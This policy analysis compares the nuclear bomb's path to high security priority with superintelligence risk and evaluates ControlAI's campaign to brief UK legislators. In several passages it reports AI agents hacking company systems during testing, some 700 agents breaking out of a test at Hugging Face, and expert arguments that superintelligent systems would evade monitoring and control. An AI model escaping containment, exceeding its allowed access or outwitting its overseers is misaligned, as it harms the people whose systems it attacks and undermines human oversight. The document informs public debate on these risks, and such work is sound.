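Nearly every member of Congress voted money for the bomb without knowing it. Even Truman learned the details only after Roosevelt died and he became president in April 1945. A briefing paper from that month, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), put the force of each bomb at 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, three months before the first test.

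Secrecy on this scale continued after the war. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), the Manhattan Project set the pattern for later secret programmes, including hidden budgets and telling Congress as little as possible.

On 6 August 1945 an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb that, by Gosling's figures, killed 70,000 people at once and 140,000 by the end of the year. Truman announced the attack within hours, and a general technical account of the project came out six days later. From then on nobody had to persuade legislators that atomic bombs were a security matter, and Congress could argue about who should control them.

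The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have given the military a strong role in atomic energy and made breaking its secrecy rules punishable by ten years in prison. Many Manhattan Project scientists, especially in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, objected that wartime control had no place in peacetime research. They organised and lobbied in Washington, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held the bill up, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon then chaired a special committee that held daily hearings and produced an alternative. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act, which put a five-member civilian commission in charge and created a permanent joint committee of Congress to oversee it.

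The scientists therefore persuaded legislators to change who would run the programme, but by then legislators already ranked the bomb highly as a threat. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s was also about what to do with weapons whose danger hardly anyone disputed. Campaigners on superintelligence have a harder job because they are trying to establish the danger and win support for a remedy at the same time.

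### Six differences between the cases

Some differences between nuclear weapons and AI explain why AI ranks lower, because they give busy politicians less reason to think about AI. A difference justifies the lower rank only if it would also give a well-informed person reason to worry less.

One reason is that nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, while superintelligence doesn't exist and has harmed nobody. Existing AI models did real harm in 2026, when they broke into companies' systems during testing, but on a far smaller scale. This difference explains a great deal about legislators, most of whom took up the nuclear question only after Hiroshima. It explains less about presidents and ministers, since Roosevelt committed the United States to serious work on the bomb nearly four years before Hiroshima. It also justifies part of the gap in ranking, because states hold about 12,000 nuclear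 warheads, some ready to launch within minutes, and a government ranking immediate threats to its citizens' lives should put those first. But governments also use threat rankings to decide what to prepare for, and if the loss-of-control argument is right, the first full demonstration of superintelligence's harm might leave no chance to prepare for another.

AI has ranked lower partly because private companies own frontier systems. Private contractors built much of the Manhattan Project, but the state owned the result, and a state that owns a weapon soon has officers, officials and committee members with reasons to keep it near the top of the list. In the United States, intelligence agencies screen new AI models before release under a voluntary partnership with the developers, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state. Trump also sees the industry as an engine of the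 stock market, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), so treating its main product as a hazard is politically risky. Private ownership doesn't justify the lower rank. A system that people can't control is just as dangerous in a company's data centre, and the government has less power to stop the work there than in its own laboratory.

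**A named adversary.** Szilard, Frisch and Peierls could all point to Hitler. They didn't know how close Germany was to a bomb, and it made little progress during the war, but the fear of a German bomb was enough to support their case. It also made their proposal attractive, because they were asking the government to build something powerful before an enemy did. The Associated Press reports that Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top security priority, so the threat of a rival state's AI already ranks high in Washington. The threat of losing control of AI has no enemy to name, and it calls for restraint, which people who fear falling behind are harder to persuade to accept. This explains why the rival-state threat has received so much more attention than loss of control. It doesn't justify the difference, since governments routinely rank pandemics and floods as serious threats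 without supposing that anyone intends them.

Early on, physicists disagreed about the bomb, much as AI researchers now disagree about superintelligence. Fermi was doubtful in 1939, the MAUD Committee was skeptical at first, and two American reviews in 1941 did not promise a weapon. The physicists came to agree because of a calculation that others in the field could repeat, using inputs they could measure.

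AI researchers have nothing like it. Their estimates of the danger are opinions, which nobody can derive from agreed facts. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, told TVW that the median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts saw about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. The survey behind such figures, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), found a median of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question described the danger. Its questions covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and most of the researchers it approached didn't answer.

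Disagreement therefore partly explains and partly justifies AI's lower rank. A minister can reasonably be less sure about the threat from superintelligence than about the threat from nuclear weapons, and still rank it high. A 5% chance of a catastrophe on that scale would outweigh nearly anything on a national risk register, so a minister who wants to rank it low has to believe that the chance is far below 5% or that government can do nothing useful about it.

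**Everyday benefits.** Many legislators use AI in their work, and some hope it will bring investment to their districts, whereas nuclear weapons have no everyday use. A familiar and helpful product is hard to think of as a weapon. Something similar slowed American work on the bomb in 1941, when, according to the MAUD Committee, most of the US uranium effort was going into producing energy. AI's benefits explain its lower rank but don't justify it, because they don't affect how large the danger is. However, society would lose much more from a ban on AI than from a ban on nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to restrict only the most capable systems.

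Officials could put numbers on the nuclear danger. They could ask how many tons of TNT a bomb would equal, how much uranium it would need, what it would cost and how long it would take, and get an answer each time. The answers were mostly wrong. The MAUD Committee's cost estimate of £5 million was about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate, while the Americans had spent $1.2 billion by early 1945, though on several production methods at once. The Hiroshima bomb was about eight times as powerful as the one the committee described, contained much more uranium, and came more than a year and a half later than the committee had hoped. The estimates were still useful because they turned a frightening idea into a proposal with a cost and a date, which other people could check and correct.

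No one can yet do this for superintelligence. Testers can measure whether a model hacks a server or deceives an evaluator, but they have no accepted way to use those results to estimate how likely people are to lose control, or when. This is probably the most important of the six differences, and it partly justifies the lower rank as well as explaining it. Frisch and Peierls could not test a bomb on a small scale either, but they could use physical theory to predict what a large one would do. The argument about control has no comparable theory behind it. A government can't sensibly treat an unmeasured danger as a small one, but it has good reason to ask for better measurements before it spends on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

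### What governments spend

By that standard, we would expect governments to spend a lot on measurement, but the US testing body has only $10 million a year and AISI about $80 million. In *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, projects that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion over ten years, about $95 billion a year.

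| Annual spending | Approximate amount | US nuclear forces cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US AI testing body | $10 million | 9,500 times as much |
| UK AISI | $80 million | 1,200 times as much |
| US nuclear forces | $95 billion | |

The 9,500-to-1 ratio of nuclear spending to the AI testing body's budget is striking, but the comparison is somewhat unfair and doesn't measure how dangerous Washington thinks each technology is. The nuclear money buys submarines, missiles, bombers and warheads, which a testing body doesn't need. The military and the intelligence agencies also spend money on AI security that doesn't appear in the testing body's budget, and AI companies pay for much of their own safety work.

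A closer comparison is the Energy Department's spending on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries and terrorists, which has been more than $2 billion a year in recent years. That programme also exists to prevent a disaster, and it still gets more than 200 times as much as the AI testing body.

The $10 million the US government now spends on AI testing is much more than the $6,000 that followed Einstein's letter, even after inflation, but tiny compared with what Roosevelt's government spent once it had a definite estimate. It is roughly what a state spends on something it wants to monitor. That might be the right level of concern if the people who doubt the danger are correct.

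### The case that the lower rank is right

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest argument for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge of them. They don't dispute that AI is improving quickly, but they argue that quick improvement in a laboratory doesn't mean quick change outside it, for the following reasons.

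A new AI method has to become a product, and then hospitals, banks and armies have to reorganise their work around it. Those later steps go only as fast as institutions can change, and they are slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because rules and caution are strongest there. A system's power also depends on what people let it access, so a highly capable system is not necessarily a powerful one. Operators can limit its access, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to shut it down. These are ordinary engineering measures that don't depend on solving the problem of giving machines the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any machine could do hugely better than trained people with AI tools at tasks like forecasting and persuasion.

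They conclude that a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing its own ends is too speculative to base policy on. They recommend that governments build resilience, meaning better defences and quicker recovery. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, as states try to do with nuclear weapons, would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will filter nearly all the information people receive. On this view, ranking superintelligence with nuclear weapons would be harmful because it would give governments and the largest companies a reason to control everyone else's access to AI.

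This is a serious case, and parts of it are right. The forecast of slow adoption fits the history of earlier technologies. It applies to the claims about both misuse and loss of control, because better defences help against both. The point about concentrated power is also sound, whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

Most of the replies come from three of the field's most respected scientists. One of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press in December 2026 that AI companies are telling governments there is "a good chance that human life ends" if they succeed, and compared going ahead to Russian roulette. According to the same report, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four. These statements are better evidence of what the companies believe than of what is true. A company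 that wanted only to impress investors could promote its product's abilities without warning that it might kill everyone, which weakens the sceptics' common reply that talk of world-ending power is good advertising.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. This is a good answer to people who merely call the danger unlikely, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor. They say that nobody has grounds for 1% or any other figure, and that a government could justify almost anything by multiplying a huge loss by an invented probability. Bengio's report makes a more careful version of his argument, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless, but if they wait for firm evidence, it may come too late to act on.

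Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, disputes the idea that people will stay in charge of AI. In April 2025 he told CBS News that humanity was like someone raising a cute tiger cub without being sure that it wouldn't want to kill them when it grew up. At a conference that August, he said that attempts to keep AI submissive would fail because systems much smarter than people would find ways around them. The analogy assumes that AI will become much smarter than people, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. If it does, the engineering controls they list look much less reassuring, because monitoring and access limits work best on a system that can't outwit the people who run them.

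So the dispute is mostly about where the danger would arise. If AI becomes dangerous only as society hands it more work, then slow adoption gives governments years of warning, and a modest rank is reasonable. If it could become dangerous inside the laboratory that builds it, how quickly hospitals and banks adopt it doesn't matter. AI companies adopt their own products much faster than anyone else, and the Associated Press describes frontier models as already writing their own internal code. The argument from slow adoption is therefore weakest for the laboratories, where the other side expects the danger to start, though this evidence doesn't show that recursive self-improvement will escape human control.

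A government that can't tell which side is right should try to find out, and the two sides nearly agree on how. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend that governments reduce the uncertainty by funding research on AI's risks and monitoring its failures. Their argument supports ranking superintelligence below nuclear weapons for now, but it doesn't justify spending only $10 million a year on the body whose tests could help show whether that ranking is wrong.

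## What have briefing campaigns achieved?

ControlAI's British campaign is the best-documented attempt to persuade legislators that superintelligence is a security threat. Between autumn 2024 and autumn 2026, it won over about one in fifteen MPs and peers, helped bring about debates in the Lords, and drafted a bill that an MP introduced in the Commons. The government refused to back the bill. Most of the numbers come from ControlAI or people close to it, though anyone can check the debates, the amendment and the bill.

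### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI's strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, has two parts, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of a group that works with ControlAI. ControlAI designs policies to stop the development of superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It also tries to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and asks each of them to take a public stance. With legislators, this means cold outreach, a briefing, a request for a signature, public remarks and finally formal action.

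Leticia García Martínez, who leads the work in Parliament, first looked for members already interested in AI. That was slow, so she started writing to members regardless of their interests, and she reports that more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She kept following up with those who didn't reply, reasoning that an overloaded office answers whatever is at the top of its inbox. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask for an introduction to a colleague.

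The briefing relies heavily on other people's authority. Few members have any reason to take García Martínez's word that AI could cause human extinction, so she shows them the 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and its list of signatories, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. She then explains that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and that nobody fully understands how the resulting systems work. She points out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to show that their products are safe before people use them. To show that voters care, she brings newspaper articles and a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87% supported requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

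ControlAI then asks legislators to support its short statement. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by December 2025.

Campaigners then encourage supporters to speak or write about the subject. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the bill and the shutdown amendment, called for an international prohibition on superintelligence in the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The last step is for supporters to use their parliamentary powers. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do", and García Martínez has since tried to mention possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

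### How far support spread

Of the 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 were to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. MPs accounted for 42% of the briefings, peers 35% and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. In May 2025 she reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had supported the campaign. A year later, lgonza put the rate at 48.5%. Her pitch may have improved, but the rate would also have risen if some lawmakers took months to decide. The later figure also excludes anyone who supported the campaign before the meeting, and it's unclear whether the earlier one did.

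By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 supporters. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. There are 650 MPs and roughly 800 peers, so the 93 were between 6% and 7% of the two Houses combined. lgonza's figure of 8.9% is too high, apparently because it compares all 125 supporters with the number of seats at Westminster. The other 32 supporters made up about 11% of members in the devolved legislatures. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after the count, so some of those 32 may have since lost their seats.

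ControlAI's theory is that the risk has to become common knowledge before anyone can deal with it, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others do too. An MP might privately find the argument about superintelligence convincing but say nothing for fear of looking foolish. Seeing that respected colleagues have already signed reduces that fear, so on this theory each signature matters mostly because it makes the next person more willing to sign.

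García Martínez says that the first supporter was the hardest to get, and that the number of supporters then grew from 10 to about 40 or 50 roughly in line with the number of briefings. After that, each new supporter took less work to win, because existing ones introduced their colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and meetings became easier to arrange. In early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

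The published totals allow a rough check. The first figure below is an estimate from the one-in-three rate.

| Date | UK supporters | Average gain per month since the previous date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-May 2025 | About 25 | 3, counting from September 2024 |
| Early December 2025 | Just over 100 | 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 5 |
| End of July 2026 | "More than 125" | Unclear, probably small |

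The number of supporters grew faster in the second half of 2025. García Martínez was briefing people at about the same pace as before, so something other than the briefings must have brought in the extra supporters. lgonza's figures also suggest this. If 48.5% of the 160 or so meetings produced a signature, meetings account for about 80 of the 125 supporters. The other 45 signed by email or had already signed when they met ControlAI. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents, so colleagues and press coverage may well have brought in many of the rest.

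But growth then slowed by about half. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125" supporters, and Sobel wrote "over 125" in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. If support had kept compounding, the totals should have risen faster each month. ControlAI may have been busy with debates and legislation by then, or it may already have recruited most of the members who were easy to persuade. Either way, the evidence fits a burst of growth in 2025 better than a lasting change once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, a threshold that García Martínez identified only in hindsight.

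### What happens when the request gets harder

The statement is fairly easy to sign. It opens by reporting what Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have said about extinction, which a signatory can accept without agreeing with them. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine. It ends by urging the government to keep a promise to regulate the most powerful systems, which a loyal Labour MP could do without worrying about superintelligence. Only one sentence commits signatories to the security claim: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". That sentence gives no date or probability, and the statement doesn't mention a ban.

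This makes the signatures hard to interpret. ControlAI describes its supporters as a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. Following a Guardian story, TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* described the same people in December 2025 as calling for tougher AI regulation. Both descriptions fit the text, and we can't tell from a signature which part an MP cared about. Some of the names are informative, though. California Insider lists Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, who both know how government decides what counts as a threat.

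In March 2026 Sobel tabled his shutdown amendment, NC12, which ControlAI helped to draft. According to ControlAI, he told The Telegraph that uncontrolled superintelligence "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May, but at most about a quarter of them sponsored NC12, which had twelve sponsors including Sobel. Support for the amendment was probably wider, because an amendment doesn't need many names and its proposer has little reason to keep collecting them.

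The next request was much more demanding. On 11 September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*).

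Seventy is about three-quarters of the 93 Westminster supporters that ControlAI had in May. The drop is small given how much the request had changed, which is some evidence that people cared what the statement said when they signed it. However, some of the 70 may never have signed the statement. Part of the letter's support may also have been a response to news that AI agents had broken into companies' systems over the summer.

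Backing the bill means backing a strong measure. The draft in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop superintelligence deliberately or recklessly, with sentences of up to life imprisonment. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. It would also restrict three kinds of "precursor" to superintelligence:

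- **Resources**, starting with computing power. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers and report any suspected offence.
- **Skills**, meaning an AI system's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology with little human direction. Work designed to produce a material improvement in one of these skills would count as facilitating superintelligence, even if it was meant to do good.
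- **Accelerants**, starting with automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work and choose goals or methods that no person has approved in advance.

The ban would therefore affect AI companies well before any of them came close to superintelligence. A company that deliberately trained a model to be much better at breaking into computer systems, perhaps to help customers find weaknesses in their own, could be committing the main offence. Someone who accepts the argument about control might well want this, since the aim is to stop before the danger arrives. But the ban goes far beyond the binding regulation in the original statement.

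### What Parliament and the government did

Peers discussed superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium, and also put questions to ministers. At question time on 26 January, the government repeated that the subject was still under debate and added that AISI was helping to identify emerging risks (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 3 February, Lord Leong, speaking for the government, listed its work with the G7, the United Nations and other bodies (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These answers committed the government to little that was new, but ministers had to answer publicly on a subject that Parliament had rarely raised before.

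The Commons did not add NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel urged the Lords to take up the idea, and in September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power there, calling it a "vital safety net" (TechRadar, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected it on 11 September, the same day as the letter to Burnham. Its spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026).

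Some people who take the danger seriously have similar doubts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a switch in one country would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the rest of the infrastructure, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, but argued that Britain also needs to depend less on foreign technology companies. These are good reasons not to rely on a British switch alone, but it could still be useful, since an AI system attacking British infrastructure might be running in a British data centre.

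On 19 October the government tabled its own, narrower amendment, intended to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, has proposed giving AISI powers in law. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* attributes his proposal to recent events such as the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, when some 700 AI agents broke out of a test. The attack is also more likely than the briefings to have prompted the government's amendment.

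Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher briefly make the case for a new law. The government said the same day that it wouldn't support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November, a Friday, when the Commons deals with private members' bills. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually wait behind others, and if time runs out, a single MP can block one by objecting. No known account shows that the bill was debated or passed that day, so its introduction is the last confirmed stage.

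The signatories had more success with their other request. In late November Burnham said that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 year, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He cited AISI's assessment. There's no sign that the letter changed his mind, although it may have shown him that the policy would have support in several parties.

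### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has tried the same method abroad with very few staff. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), and his colleagues report in an update that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all by March 2026. More than 100 of them were in Canada and Germany, where it had one employee in each country, and the number of lawmakers briefed there had doubled in two months. It had also briefed more than 90 congressional offices in the United States.

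Canada has the clearest results. ControlAI says that its briefings led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. Hearings are a stronger result than signatures because they use a committee's limited time and put testimony on the record. But all of these witnesses belong to organisations that want to stop or slow the race to superintelligence, so members who heard only them would not have heard the best case against their view.

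In Germany, ControlAI has published the number of lawmakers it has met but no comparable results. In the United States, lgonza reports that the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices over about nine months, reaching about 3% of members and a sixth of offices. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count that García Martínez quotes, although those lobbyists also worked on many other subjects.

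Out-Law reports that ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans, but this doesn't show that ControlAI helped with the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. Researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed that bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. Their warnings may persuade a senator more than a campaigner's would.

Other groups' work also makes it harder to say what ControlAI achieved. MIRI staff speak to legislators and reporters, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network has testified to Congress about the race to superintelligence. When Sobel called for a prohibition in December 2025, he mentioned an open letter he had just signed with AI experts and public figures, which was probably the Future of Life Institute's statement from that October. So Sobel, ControlAI's most active supporter in Parliament, had almost certainly heard the case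 for a ban from more than one organisation.

### Is the record as good as it looks?

lgonza's assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for the speed of its recruitment. The authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI was able to comment on their draft. They also published the figures behind their conclusion, which makes it possible to check. The table gives the campaigns that come closest to ControlAI in asking individual parliamentarians for a specific commitment.

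| Campaign | Aim | Supporters | Time | Supporters per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | Regulation of the most powerful AI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | 8 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 4 |

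ControlAI looks fast here partly because its total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. It recruited about three MPs a month, compared with seven for the People's Pledge and ten for the Big Ask. The 16 months are also counted from December 2024, although García Martínez had started asking for support in September. ControlAI was not clearly the most efficient campaign either. With about three staff working on Parliament, it gained 25 to 31 supporters per employee per year, depending on the start date. Zero Hour gained 22 to 45, though it also had 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs.

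The strongest point in ControlAI's favour is that it started with an unfamiliar issue and no contacts. By contrast, the People's Pledge could draw on decades of Conservative opposition to the EU, and most people already accepted climate change when Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in 2005. However, an unfamiliar issue has few organised opponents in Parliament, and the parties have not yet taken sides on it. The Big Ask's supporters signed an early day motion, which lgonza describes as little more than adding a name to a list. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as demanding, although signing its statement also means adding a name to a list.

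The campaigns differ most in what followed. The government put a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the Big Ask began, and the bill became law two years later. After a similar time, ControlAI had an amendment from a dozen backbenchers. It may be unfair to expect more so soon. But signatures are a means to an end, and how quickly ControlAI collected them is a poor reason to conclude, as lgonza does, that its campaign is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk.

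A bigger problem with the conversion rate is that lawmakers chose whether to accept a meeting. ControlAI says it wrote to all of the UK's legislators, of whom there are about 1,700, and it has held some 160 meetings, so roughly nine in ten haven't had one. Those who accepted were presumably more open to the warning than the rest, and some might have signed without a briefing. The 48.5% rate therefore doesn't mean that half of Parliament would sign if ControlAI briefed everyone. To measure the effect of a briefing, someone would have to choose at random which lawmakers to brief first, as researchers have done in some experiments on other subjects.

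Other events could also explain part of the record. García Martínez herself mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress. Later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta then reported incidents of their own. On 9 September, two days before the letter to Burnham, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. Soon afterwards the Labour MP Darren Jones published his own open letter urging the United Nations to intervene, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

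ControlAI had its 125 supporters, the two Lords debates and NC12 before the July attack, so the attack can't explain them. Sobel had also called for a prohibition seven months earlier. The briefings probably deserve much of the credit for these early results. They deserve less for the September letter, because by then any MP who read the news had a fresh reason to sign. But someone still has to draft a bill or organise a letter, and ControlAI had spent two years preparing people to respond.

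### Who gets to see ministers

ControlAI has spent most of its effort on people who can't make government policy. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI involving ministers in official records from October 2024 to December 2025. The technology department held 314 of them, or about five a week. Its ministers met industry representatives 8.7 times as often as anyone else. They met Google and its subsidiary DeepMind 37 times, and all non-industry groups combined 28 times. ControlAI had about one recorded ministerial meeting in the period, and none at the technology department. It had also briefed the prime minister's office, but before Burnham took over.

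A technology minister ought to meet technology companies, and many of the meetings were probably about investment, data centres or copyright. Some of the 530 meetings may also not have been with industry. At 8.7 to one, the technology department's 28 non-industry meetings imply about 244 with industry, which leaves around 40 of its 314 meetings unaccounted for. But the records omit informal contacts and meetings with ministers' special advisers, so companies probably had more access than the records show.

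A government that wants AI investment might have refused a ban anyway, so none of this proves that companies talked ministers out of one. Backbenchers and peers also hear from the industry. In June 2026 Lord McNally, who sits on the Lords committee that covers AI, said that the committee's briefings "seemed to come from two directions", one of them the technology sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). MPs and their staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that hearing about the risks was refreshing.

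By citing famous names, ControlAI gets a busy MP to take an unfamiliar claim seriously within minutes, and García Martínez keeps the technical detail light so that MPs can remember the argument and repeat it. But an MP who signed because Hinton is worried has little to say in reply when another distinguished scientist, or a company planning a data centre in the constituency, says Hinton is wrong. A minister weighing a ban would hear that objection often, and would need to understand the argument well enough to judge it.

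## What do experiments show about informing legislators?

Nearly half the lawmakers ControlAI briefed later supported it, but nobody knows how many would have done so without a briefing. Experiments on other subjects give a rough idea of what a briefing adds. In the best of them, a short briefing from a trusted insider won about five extra supporters for every hundred legislators. Information from outside lobbyists had no measurable effect.

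Those experiments were about veterans' benefits and college funding in American states, which are very different from superintelligence. But unlike a campaign's own records, they show what legislators did when nobody briefed them.

### Why a campaign can't measure its own effect

Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more interested in the issue than those who decline, so comparing the two groups doesn't show the meeting's effect. Comparing lawmakers' opinions before and after a campaign doesn't show its effect either, because opinions also change for other reasons. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* found that between 2022 and 2023 local officials became more pessimistic about AI's long-term effects and more favourable to regulating it. If a campaign had briefed all of them between the two surveys, it could have appeared to cause this change even if it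 had no effect.

A randomised field experiment avoids both problems. Researchers randomly choose which legislators get a briefing, and later compare the two groups. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar on average in party, seniority, curiosity and everything else, including traits nobody measured. They also read the same news. So if the briefed group ends up more supportive, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the briefing is the likely cause.

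Researchers usually compare everyone they assigned to a briefing with everyone they didn't, even if some of the first group never turned up. They call the result an intention-to-treat estimate. Unlike a conversion rate, it counts the people who declined to meet.

In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes a Southern state legislature that had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs. The median member of the lower house cosponsored, or publicly signed on to, 12.5% of veterans bills before the change and 4.7% after it. Perhaps members had relied on the committee for information and wouldn't back bills they no longer understood. But other things may have changed at the same time, and party leaders generally choose when to share information and with whom. Zelizer therefore tested the idea by supplying information himself, at random.

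### Getting a legislator's attention

The closest experiment on AI tested an earlier step, whether legislators would take any interest. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran it in late 2021, around the time of the questionnaire they later analysed with Robin Jacobson. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed about 7,300 state legislative offices and varied the message at random.

Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of faulty facial recognition, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails gave only background on the think tank. Each email also invited the legislator to a webinar, and the researchers counted clicks, registrations and attendance.

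Schiff and Schiff (2023) report in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%. They treat the two as equally effective. Both figures are relative increases, so the increases in percentage points are smaller. If 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would bring that number to between 13 and 14.

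The emails also differed in emphasis, with some stressing economic and geopolitical competition and others stressing social and ethical harm. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislators were equally interested in both, whatever their party. Offices responded more if they were in states that had not yet legislated on AI, or in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

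This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to brief lawmakers on superintelligence, because unfamiliarity with AI didn't put legislators off. It also fits Leticia García Martínez's experience that more parliamentarians than she expected would agree to meet. But clicking a link is at most a step toward awareness, and the experiment didn't track whether legislators went on to take a position. Its stories were also easier to tell, since Williams had really been arrested, while a story about losing control of a superintelligence has to be a forecast. And the emails went out about a year before ChatGPT, when a message about AI was presumably more novel to legislators than it is now.

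### What a briefing changes

Zelizer's first experiment comes closest to a clean test of a briefing. It covered 76 members of the Southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. For each member, Zelizer chose four of the bills at random, and a staffer from the legislature's Veterans Caucus visited the member to go through them. This let Zelizer compare 304 member-bill pairs that had a briefing with 912 that did not.

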